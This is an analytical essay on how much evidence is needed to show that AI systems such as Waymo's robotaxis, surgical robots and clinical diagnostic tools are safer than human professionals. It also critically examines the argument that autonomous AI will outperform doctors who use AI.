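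People expect errors on difficult cases and check those more carefully, but an AI system may fail on easy ones. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, says that about 95% of the situations in which self-driving cars crash or disengage are routine for a human driver.

### What a run of successes proves

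Suppose a system has worked n times without failing, and each use has the same chance p of failure, independent of the others. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. That gives an approximation anyone can do in their head:

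p ≈ 3/n

A hundred uses without a failure therefore put the 95% upper bound at about 3%, and a thousand put it at 0.3%.

The surgical robot SRT-H shows how little a short run of successes proves. Ji Woong (Brian) Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical used AI to guide a da Vinci robot with no surgeon at the controls. According to The Robot Report, the system learned from captioned videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers, and its gallbladder procedure consisted of 17 tasks, such as gripping ducts and arteries, placing clips and cutting. The paper's abstract, quoted by Medical Brief, reports a 100% success rate, but on only eight gallbladders outside the body.

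With n = 8, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 31%. (The 3/n approximation, which is inaccurate for so few cases, gives 37.5%.) A robot that failed one operation in ten would still complete eight in a row 43% of the time.

Counting the 17 tasks in each operation separately does not lower the upper bound on the operation's failure rate. The robot completed 136 tasks without a failure, which puts the upper bound at 2.2% per task. But an operation succeeds only if all 17 tasks do, and a 2.2% risk on each task again gives a 31% risk for the whole operation.

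To show that the robot seriously injures the bile duct in fewer than 0.2% of operations, roughly the rate for keyhole surgery in the Medicare records, its developers would need about 1,500 operations in a row without such an injury. Those operations would have to be on living patients, who bleed and breathe. The developers would also have to define whether an operation with human help counts as a success, because the abstract describes the robot as working without human intervention, while *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* mentions "routine help from humans". SRT-H's eight successes are still good evidence that a robot can do the task at all, which was the point of the experiment.

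A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Developers therefore can't discard a failed attempt and restart the count, unless they have changed the system and their claim covers only the new version.

### How many cases it takes to compare two harm rates

Comparing an AI system with professionals is harder than putting a limit on its failures, because chance affects both groups. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

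n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true harm rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power).

Take harm rates of 0.2% and 0.7%, the adjusted rates of bile duct injury that Kalata and colleagues found for keyhole and robotic surgery. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.001996 + 0.006951) ÷ 0.000025, or about 2,800 cases per group. Smaller differences need far more:

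| Harm rates | Difference | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% and 0.7% | 0.5 points | 2,800 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 0.2 points | 11,700 |
| 0.2% and 0.3% | 0.1 points | 39,000 |
| 0.2% and 0.25% | 0.05 points | 141,000 |

The required number of cases grows so quickly because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates. In 2,800 cases, researchers would expect about six harms at a rate of 0.2% and 20 at a rate of 0.7%, a difference that chance would seldom hide. At a rate of 0.25%, they would expect seven. Chance alone often moves a count of six by two or three, so 2,800 cases are too few to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.25%.

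### When copies of one model fail together

These formulas assume that each case is independent, and copies of one AI model can break that assumption by failing on the same kind of case. This matters when a hospital uses one system to check another. If two doctors each miss 1% of tumours and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 1 tumour in 10,000. Two copies of a model may miss exactly the same tumours, in which case the second copy catches none that the first missed.

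Correlation also reduces what a large test can show. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of cases in each group, such as a hospital, and r is the correlation between results within a group. If r is 0, the cases are independent. If r is 1, every case in a group turns out the same way, so researchers learn no more from the whole group than from one case.

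Suppose researchers test a system on 10,000 cases, 100 from each of 100 hospitals, and the correlation between cases from the same hospital is only 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 10,000 cases carry as much information as about 1,700 independent ones. If the system never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would be nearly 0.2% instead of 0.03%.

More cases from the same hospitals would hardly help. Even a million from each would provide no more information than 2,000 independent cases (100 hospitals divided by 0.05), so the researchers would do better to recruit more hospitals. They would also have to guess r or take it from another study, because they cannot tell from a record without failures whether failures cluster.

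Many driverless taxis have already failed at the same time. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, many of the cars run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, stopped and jammed major junctions, as Zipper describes. People also drive badly when the lights go out, but they don't all make the same mistake at once. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they might drive into closed construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Identical software lets a company repair a whole fleet at once, but Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, reports that a software fix has not always solved the problem.

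A long record of separate accidents is weak evidence about the risk of a single fault causing many crashes at once. For example, a fault that appears once in ten years and causes 100 crashes in a single day adds an average of ten crashes a year, but the fleet's record would probably show no sign of it for years beforehand.

### The 275 million miles

Outside medicine, driving offers the fullest evidence on whether AI is safer than people at a dangerous task. American companies must report crashes involving their driverless cars, and police records show how often people crash.

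*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The report used a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Its best-known figure comes from the zero-failure bound, which divides 3 by that rate. The cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

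Kalra and Paddock added that supporting some claims would take hundreds of billions of miles of driving. By a standard calculation, self-driving cars that halved the death rate would need about 2.4 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that they were safer than human drivers, and cars that cut it by a fifth would need about 17 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale.

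The argument assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. It also applies only when the sole evidence is distance driven without a fatal accident. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare them much sooner.

### Waymo's record on injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of people driving in the same places:

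| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, but about 58 would have occurred at the human rate. Even allowing for chance variation in such a small count, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

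Waymo builds its human benchmark from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little to compare. It then weights the human crash rates toward the areas where its cars drive most. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their overall rate is three. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair human benchmark is five.

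Waymo also adjusts the human rate for injury crashes upward, because a federal estimate suggests that people don't report 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The company doesn't correct the other two human rates, which probably makes people look slightly safer than they are. It also doesn't match human and Waymo driving by time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers don't include it.

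Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines*. To account for unreported crashes, they read companies' descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Many incidents were trivial, and only 22% of the crashes passed this test, even counting the doubtful ones. Over 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%).

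The judgements were subjective, and the mileage data came from Waymo. But Teoh and colleagues reached the same broad conclusion as the company by a different method, which makes that conclusion more credible. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' figure is lower, at 1.27, because they did not correct for unreported crashes or give busy streets more weight, and because they used a wider region that includes Oakland. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below the first benchmark and 47% below the second. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human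 drivers much better than it supports any particular percentage.

Empty cars explain part of the benefit. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without passengers, so there are fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of crashes involving an empty Waymo damaged only property, compared with 55% when someone was inside. However, crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes, and Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. An empty car can also hit a pedestrian, and Waymo counted seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where 93 would be expected at the human rate.

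Some comparisons that were uncertain at first became clear with more mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo could therefore have been much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists. Over more than five times the mileage, Waymo counted nine crashes that injured cyclists, where 65 would be expected at the human rate. The comparison for head-on collisions is still uncertain, with nine crashes that deployed an airbag against an expected 13.

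### Why the record on deaths is still inconclusive

Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes after about 127 million miles, though it was not directly responsible for either. Two deaths in 127 million miles is about one per 64 million. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that by this simple division, Waymo has a higher death rate than American drivers, who average about one death per 80 million miles.

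Two fatal crashes are too few to compare Waymo's rate with the human average. The 95% interval runs from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, so Waymo's true rate could be more than four times the human average or less than a sixth of it.

Raifman's division also mixes two units. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure counts one death for the miles of both cars, but a company's record counts a fatal crash for each of its cars involved, even if the other driver caused it. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. On city streets, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. By that measure, Waymo looks slightly better than human drivers instead of slightly worse, but neither result is strong evidence.

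At the same human rate, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes by June 2026. Even if it had no more after the first two, the difference between two and six would not quite rule out luck. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Koopman estimates that about 2 billion miles would allow a clear comparison.

People disagree about whether Waymo is safer than human drivers partly because they look at different outcomes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies on serious injuries, which it puts at about a tenth of the human rate per mile. Zipper gives much more weight to deaths. The evidence on injuries is now strong for the streets where Waymo drives, and Zipper's conclusion that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is less likely to end in a crash looks too cautious, at least for Waymo. But the claim that Waymo's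 cars save lives still assumes that deaths fall along with serious injuries. That is likely but not certain, because a rare fault could kill people without first causing many lesser injuries.

### Other objections to Waymo's comparison

Liu objected in January 2026 that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, while people also drive on much faster roads. Excluding freeways from the human data answers part of this objection, but the results still apply only to city streets. Liu also said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of self-driving safety. The IIHS study, which appeared six months later, partly addresses that complaint.

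The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is reasonable for judging whether Waymo improves on existing traffic, but it can't show that the cars outperform professional drivers. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* argues that New York should require a comparison with taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers before it licenses robotaxis. Waymo says no public data would allow that comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

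Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, described the July 2026 version of the New York report, which found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire drivers. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. The finding would have been weak even with sound data, because it was based on only three Waymo crashes and 16 by for-hire drivers. With so few crashes, the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 5. Open Plans now calls Waymo's preliminary safety record encouraging.

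Koopman also argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, because the new version could be much worse. Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool versions of a safety technology, and that splitting the data makes the results less precise. A reset now looks feasible for injuries. Waymo (2026) put its total at more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so its cars drove about 50 million in the next three months. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes and ten crashes with serious injuries. If the whole fleet ran one version for three months, the company could see whether that version still had much lower injury rates than human drivers. It could not do the same for deaths, since human drivers would have only about one fatal crash over that distance.

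Missy Cummings, who directs a centre on autonomy at George Mason University, points out that remote workers sometimes help the cars, which could affect the cars' safety record. An outside auditor found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry standards, but that doesn't show how many crashes the workers prevented. The record therefore reflects the cars and the workers together, and might not hold if Waymo halved the number of workers.

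### Looking for rare failures on purpose

Developers can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, but it depends on how realistic the simulation was, and testing on crashes that people caused can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

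Medical researchers can do something similar with stored cases. If one emergency patient in 1,000 has a torn aorta, a test on 1,000 consecutive patients will include about one. A test on 1,000 stored scans that all show a torn aorta could put an upper bound of 0.3% on how often an AI system misses it. The researchers would have to mix in scans from healthy patients, since a system that diagnosed a torn aorta in everyone would otherwise pass. They would also have to know in advance which dangerous conditions to collect, so the test can't find failures that nobody has thought to look for.

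## Evidence from real patients: AI alone, professionals alone and both together

Testing an AI system on stored scans can show how often it misses a torn aorta, but not whether more patients survive when a hospital uses it. To learn that, researchers have to compare real patients and decide whether to test the AI alone or with a doctor using it.

### Three claims and the groups each one needs

"AI outperforms doctors" can mean three different things, and people often use evidence for one of them to support another.

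| Claim | Groups that researchers must compare |
|---|---|
| AI beats professionals | AI alone and professionals alone |
| AI helps professionals | Professionals with AI and professionals without it |
| AI does better without professionals | AI alone and professionals with AI |

A trial with two groups can test only one of these three claims. All three need testing, because AI might help doctors a great deal yet perform better alone, or it might outperform doctors and do even better when working with them.

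Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) came close to a three-way comparison in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 doctors written cases adapted from real patients, and randomly chose half of them to use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources. The doctors without GPT-4 had a median score of 74%. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 did much better than the doctors but hardly helped them, so this experiment supports the claim that AI is no use to doctors as strongly as it supports the claim that AI is far better than they are.

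The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had no training in how to prompt it. A follow-up suggests that such details matter. In 2025, Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions, again using written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, and within a point of GPT-4 alone. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was imprecise, with a confidence interval of about eight points either way, but it gives no sign that the doctors worsened the model's performance.

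### What MASAI showed about mammograms

MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, tested whether AI helps radiologists. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one. Because a radiologist read every mammogram, the trial did not test AI alone.

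The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They are often more aggressive than those that screening finds. A drop in interval cancers is therefore better evidence of benefit than a rise in detected cancers, since some detected cancers would never have harmed the patient. But the interval cancer rate is still a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer.

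*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, which AI-supported screening narrowly met. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%.

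The 12% difference was 82 interval cancers against 93. If AI prevents 12% of interval cancers, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of showing it. Many readers will still have got the impression that AI caused the reduction, because ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented it that way, and the radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called it a clinically relevant improvement.

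The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers is much stronger. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the group without AI, with similar false alarm rates (1.5% and 1.4%). Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

However, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. The two groups were almost the same size, so most of the extra cancers were probably ones that would otherwise not have been diagnosed within two years. Radiologists might have found some of them at the next screening, when they could have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Both kinds raise sensitivity equally. Even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity to 78%.

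The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 versus 59). This is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues presented the comparison as descriptive, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time.

The most useful result for a hospital may be that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. The trial fairly reliably rules out a large rise in interval cancers as a result. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Public bodies and a cancer charity paid for it, so its funding is less of a concern than in many studies of AI.

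### AI advice in hospitals and clinics

Few trials of AI have measured deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reported one that did, a randomised trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. Software read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and in one group it warned the doctor if the patient seemed likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group and 4.3% of the comparison group had died (hazard ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

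Mortality is the kind of outcome that matters most, and the apparent benefit is large, at about one death avoided for every 140 patients. But the confidence interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no effect, and a single trial with a borderline result needs repeating. One secondary result, a 93% lower rate of cardiac death among high-risk patients, is implausibly large and probably reflects a very small number of deaths. The software drew doctors' attention to patients in danger, who then received more intensive care, so the trial doesn't show that the software judged patients' conditions better than a cardiologist.

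*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, while others worked without it. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

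Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. Fewer errors should eventually mean healthier patients, but most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect this way. Some of the improvement may also have been in the records instead of the care, because AI Consult prompted clinicians to write fuller notes and the reviewers judged the notes. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, took part in the study. Korom and colleagues say the results depended on actively encouraging clinicians to use AI Consult, so a clinic that simply installs it would probably see less improvement.

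These studies, like the colonoscopy trials in which AI helped doctors find more growths, all compare professionals who have AI with professionals who don't. The evidence is best for medical images. Based on randomised trials, *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) calls more accurate reading of images AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far.

### When AI questions the patient

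An AI system working alone would have to get the facts from the patient. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a language model built to do this. In a randomised study with 159 scenarios, trained actors played patients and held typed conversations with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors. Neither the actors nor the specialists who rated the conversations were told which ones were with AMIE.

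The specialists much preferred AMIE. The figures come from a reply by two of its admirers in Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, and show how often the specialists gave a favourable rating:

| Part of the interview | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Symptoms elsewhere in the body | 88% | 35% |
| Past illnesses | 85% | 50% |
| Medicines | 68% | 45% |
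| Family history | 50% | 21% |

AMIE also prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and the doctors in 37%, according to epocrates.

It is hard to believe that qualified doctors diagnose patients so badly in their own clinics. As in Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, the typed format favoured the AI, which can write a long, thorough message in seconds. The study is good evidence that AMIE can conduct a medical interview by text, but it probably exaggerates AMIE's lead over doctors who can see and examine the patient. *Towards a Medical Superintelligence*, the Massachusetts Medical Society's report of a talk by the physician Adam Rodman, makes the more modest claim that AMIE performs comparably to primary care doctors, and mentions that live clinical trials were under way.

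Dan Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 461 virtual urgent care visits at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles for a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Before each visit, an AI system from the company K Health questioned the patient in an online chat and produced recommendations, which the doctor could see. Experienced physicians then compared the AI's initial recommendations with the doctor's final decisions. They rated 77% of the AI's recommendations and 67% of the doctors' as optimal. The AI did better in 21% of visits, the doctors did better in 11%, and there was no difference in the rest.

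Zeltzer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know whether the doctors had looked at the AI's recommendations, so their study does not prove that AI does better without doctors, although people cite it as proof. If the doctors read the advice and rejected it, the study compares AI alone with doctors using AI. If they never opened it, the study compares AI alone with doctors alone and can't show that doctors make an AI system worse.

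The result has other weaknesses. K Health funded the study. The physicians who graded the recommendations knew which had come from the AI, whereas the graders in the study of OpenAI's o1 did not, as Fortune (2026) noted. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that most of the patients had simple respiratory or urinary complaints, and that in 21% of cases the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation. A clinic without doctors would have had to send those patients elsewhere. The study also measured the graders' opinion of each decision, not whether patients took longer to recover when their doctors departed from the AI's advice.

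A small 2023 trial randomly assigned 32 people with type 2 diabetes to adjust their insulin dose with a voice-based AI or under standard care. Those using the AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Doctors already use simple rules to adjust insulin, so the AI probably did better because it could talk to patients every day, not because it had better judgement. Patients benefit whatever the reason, but the trial provides little evidence about harder decisions.

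### The argument that AI alone will be best

In August 2026, *JAMA* published "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" by Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, his colleague Abe Baker-Butler, and the investors and entrepreneurs Vinod and Neal Khosla. This is the essay that predicted autonomous AI would be ready for some medical tasks by 2030, and its argument has roughly these steps:

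1. AI alone already does better than doctors alone at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosis, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease.
2. AI can do these tasks with real patients, and not only when someone hands it a tidy summary of the facts.
3. When AI alone is better than doctors alone, adding a doctor makes the results worse.
4. AI is improving quickly, so its lead over doctors will grow.
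5. Whatever else doctors contribute is not worth the extra mistakes.

Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI-based clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI, so both stand to gain if people accept the argument. The American Medical Association (AMA), the argument's most prominent opponent, represents doctors, who stand to lose. We can't judge whether the argument is right from these interests.

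#### Does AI already beat doctors at the five tasks?

Besides AMIE, the essay cites a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine doctors, working on 302 of those cases, did so 15.9% of the time. The essay also cites MAI-DxO's fourfold lead over doctors who could not look anything up.

*American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026) reports that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the studies were simulations and not blinded experiments. The point about simulation is sound, though a study can be both simulated and blinded, as AMIE's was. The cardiologist Eric Topol made the same objection, writing that the claim "remains unproven" (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Emanuel agreed that only a few of the studies had taken place in real clinical care, and said this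 was because a lack of rules about regulation, liability and payment makes such studies hard to run.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* urges caution, based on medicine's long experience with quality improvement. Hospitals have traditionally judged quality by structure, process and outcome, a scheme from the researcher Avedis Donabedian. A correct diagnosis is part of process, so it does not by itself show a better outcome.

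Emanuel and colleagues were also selective about older models. They dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies had used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fair reason to leave it out of a forecast, since the failures of old models don't reliably predict how new ones will perform. But they also cite the successes of GPT-4, o3 and o1-preview, which epocrates notes have been replaced by newer models too. Those successes still show that AI can do the tasks, but they don't show how well any system now on sale would do in a clinic.

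On written cases, the first step of the argument is well supported for diagnosis but less certain for the other tasks. For patients' health, it is mostly a prediction.

#### Can AI get the facts from real patients?

In "On Straw Men and Doormen", Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, replied to the essay. He agreed that AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis and treatment decisions when it has "a curated set of facts". But patients often don't know which facts matter, so he thought a doctor would still have to draw those facts out.

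His evidence, and apparently some of Whyte's, was an Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and were asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, such as call an ambulance or wait. They were randomly assigned to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

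| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better on either question than the control group, who had no AI. Both groups were members of the public and no doctors took part, so the experiment doesn't show that AI is worse than doctors, although it is sometimes taken as evidence of that.

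In a reply that Wachter published in September, Emanuel and Baker-Butler called it "just a bad study". Their main objection was that the participants were describing somebody else's symptoms rather than their own, and could leave out important details. For example, a scenario might describe the worst headache of the patient's life, and the participant might tell the chatbot only that it was a bad headache. They argued that someone who had that headache would mention how severe it was.

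This is a reasonable criticism, but it applies to their own evidence too. The patients in the AMIE study were actors, also presenting somebody else's symptoms from a script. If that makes the Oxford study worthless, AMIE's results can't count for much either. The participants also weren't the only source of errors. When the researchers read 30 of the conversations, they found that people left out information or got it wrong, but also that chatbots gave misleading or incorrect answers (Nature Asia, 2026).

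A better explanation for the conflicting results is that the studies tested different kinds of system. Google built AMIE to lead an interview, while Bean and colleagues tested now-outdated general-purpose chatbots that mostly answered what people asked. A system that asks the right questions may not need a doctor to ask them, and Zeltzer's study suggests that such a system can work for simple complaints. Wachter himself expects AI to learn to make sense of messy cases eventually. The Oxford study still shows that a model's score on complete written cases can be a very poor guide to how well people do when they use it.

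#### Does adding a doctor make AI worse?

This is the most original part of the argument, and it matters most in practice because hospitals and regulators usually treat a doctor's supervision as a safeguard. Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.

The arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose an AI system is right in a share *a* of cases, and a doctor corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overrules a share *w* of its correct answers. Together they are right in

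a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

of cases, which is better than the AI alone only if

w < c(1 − a)/a

Suppose a doctor catches half of an AI's errors. If the AI is 90% accurate, the doctor improves overall accuracy only by wrongly overruling fewer than about one in 18 of its correct answers. The limit is about one in 200 if the AI is 99% accurate, and about one in 2,000 if it is 99.9% accurate. Few people would overrule correct answers that rarely. So if all errors are equally serious and the doctor reviews everything, Emanuel is right that supervision gets harder to justify as AI improves.

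Neither condition has to hold. A doctor could lower the overall accuracy and still do more good than harm, because wrongly overruling the AI may lead to an unnecessary blood test, while catching one of its errors may save a life. A hospital can also decide which cases a person reviews. In MASAI, the software sent only the riskier mammograms to a second radiologist, which is very different from letting a doctor read the AI's answer and decide what to do with it.

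Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that people and AI together did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Emanuel and colleagues blame this on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject advice from a program even when they know it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found this tendency, which is strongest among experts.

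The meta-analysis is good evidence that simply putting a person and an AI together often wastes some of the AI's ability, but it is weaker evidence about medicine in 2030. The experiments dated from January 2020 to June 2023, so nearly all are older than the models whose failures Emanuel and colleagues set aside as out of date. Few participants had much practice with the AI they were using.

The evidence from medicine alone also supports a milder conclusion than the essay's. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors with AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone nor surpassed the best" of the two, which means that the doctors added nothing, but not that they did harm. Rodman likewise said that doctors using AI did not beat AI alone in several trials, and that in some cases they made the decision worse. Goh's two experiments were also mixed, with the doctors falling far behind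 GPT-4 in one and roughly matching it in the other.

The essay makes an exception for radiology, where Emanuel and colleagues accept that doctors and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. The essay's argument therefore does not yet apply to the field with the best trials, where researchers have tested AI most thoroughly on patients.

#### Will AI's lead keep growing?

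AI models have improved very quickly, and they will very likely do better on these tasks in 2030 than they did in the studies the essay cites. Emanuel and colleagues compare medicine with chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and computers alone were better than the best teams of people and computers by 2017.

But for some years in between, the teams were stronger than either, and the essay gives little reason to think that every medical task has passed that stage. Chess also has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and the result is known within hours. A program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every loss. A doctor or an AI system that sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never get feedback on the error.

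Emanuel and colleagues also expect doctors to get worse, because relying on AI may erode their skills. There is little evidence for this so far.

#### Do doctors do more than these tasks?

Wachter's title refers to a story about a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door. The door works, but nobody greets guests, calls taxis or watches strangers, and the hotel realizes too late that the doorman did more than open the door. Wachter thinks that doctors also do many things that a list of cognitive tasks leaves out, and that patients will keep valuing them. Whyte similarly argued in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. He asked Owens whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

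Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that doormen don't kill people. They wrote that doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year, and that between 15% and 35% of older people living at home receive drugs that experts consider unsuitable for them. They compared keeping doctors involved to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they said kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. Waymo's record on deaths is still inconclusive, so this figure is weak evidence.

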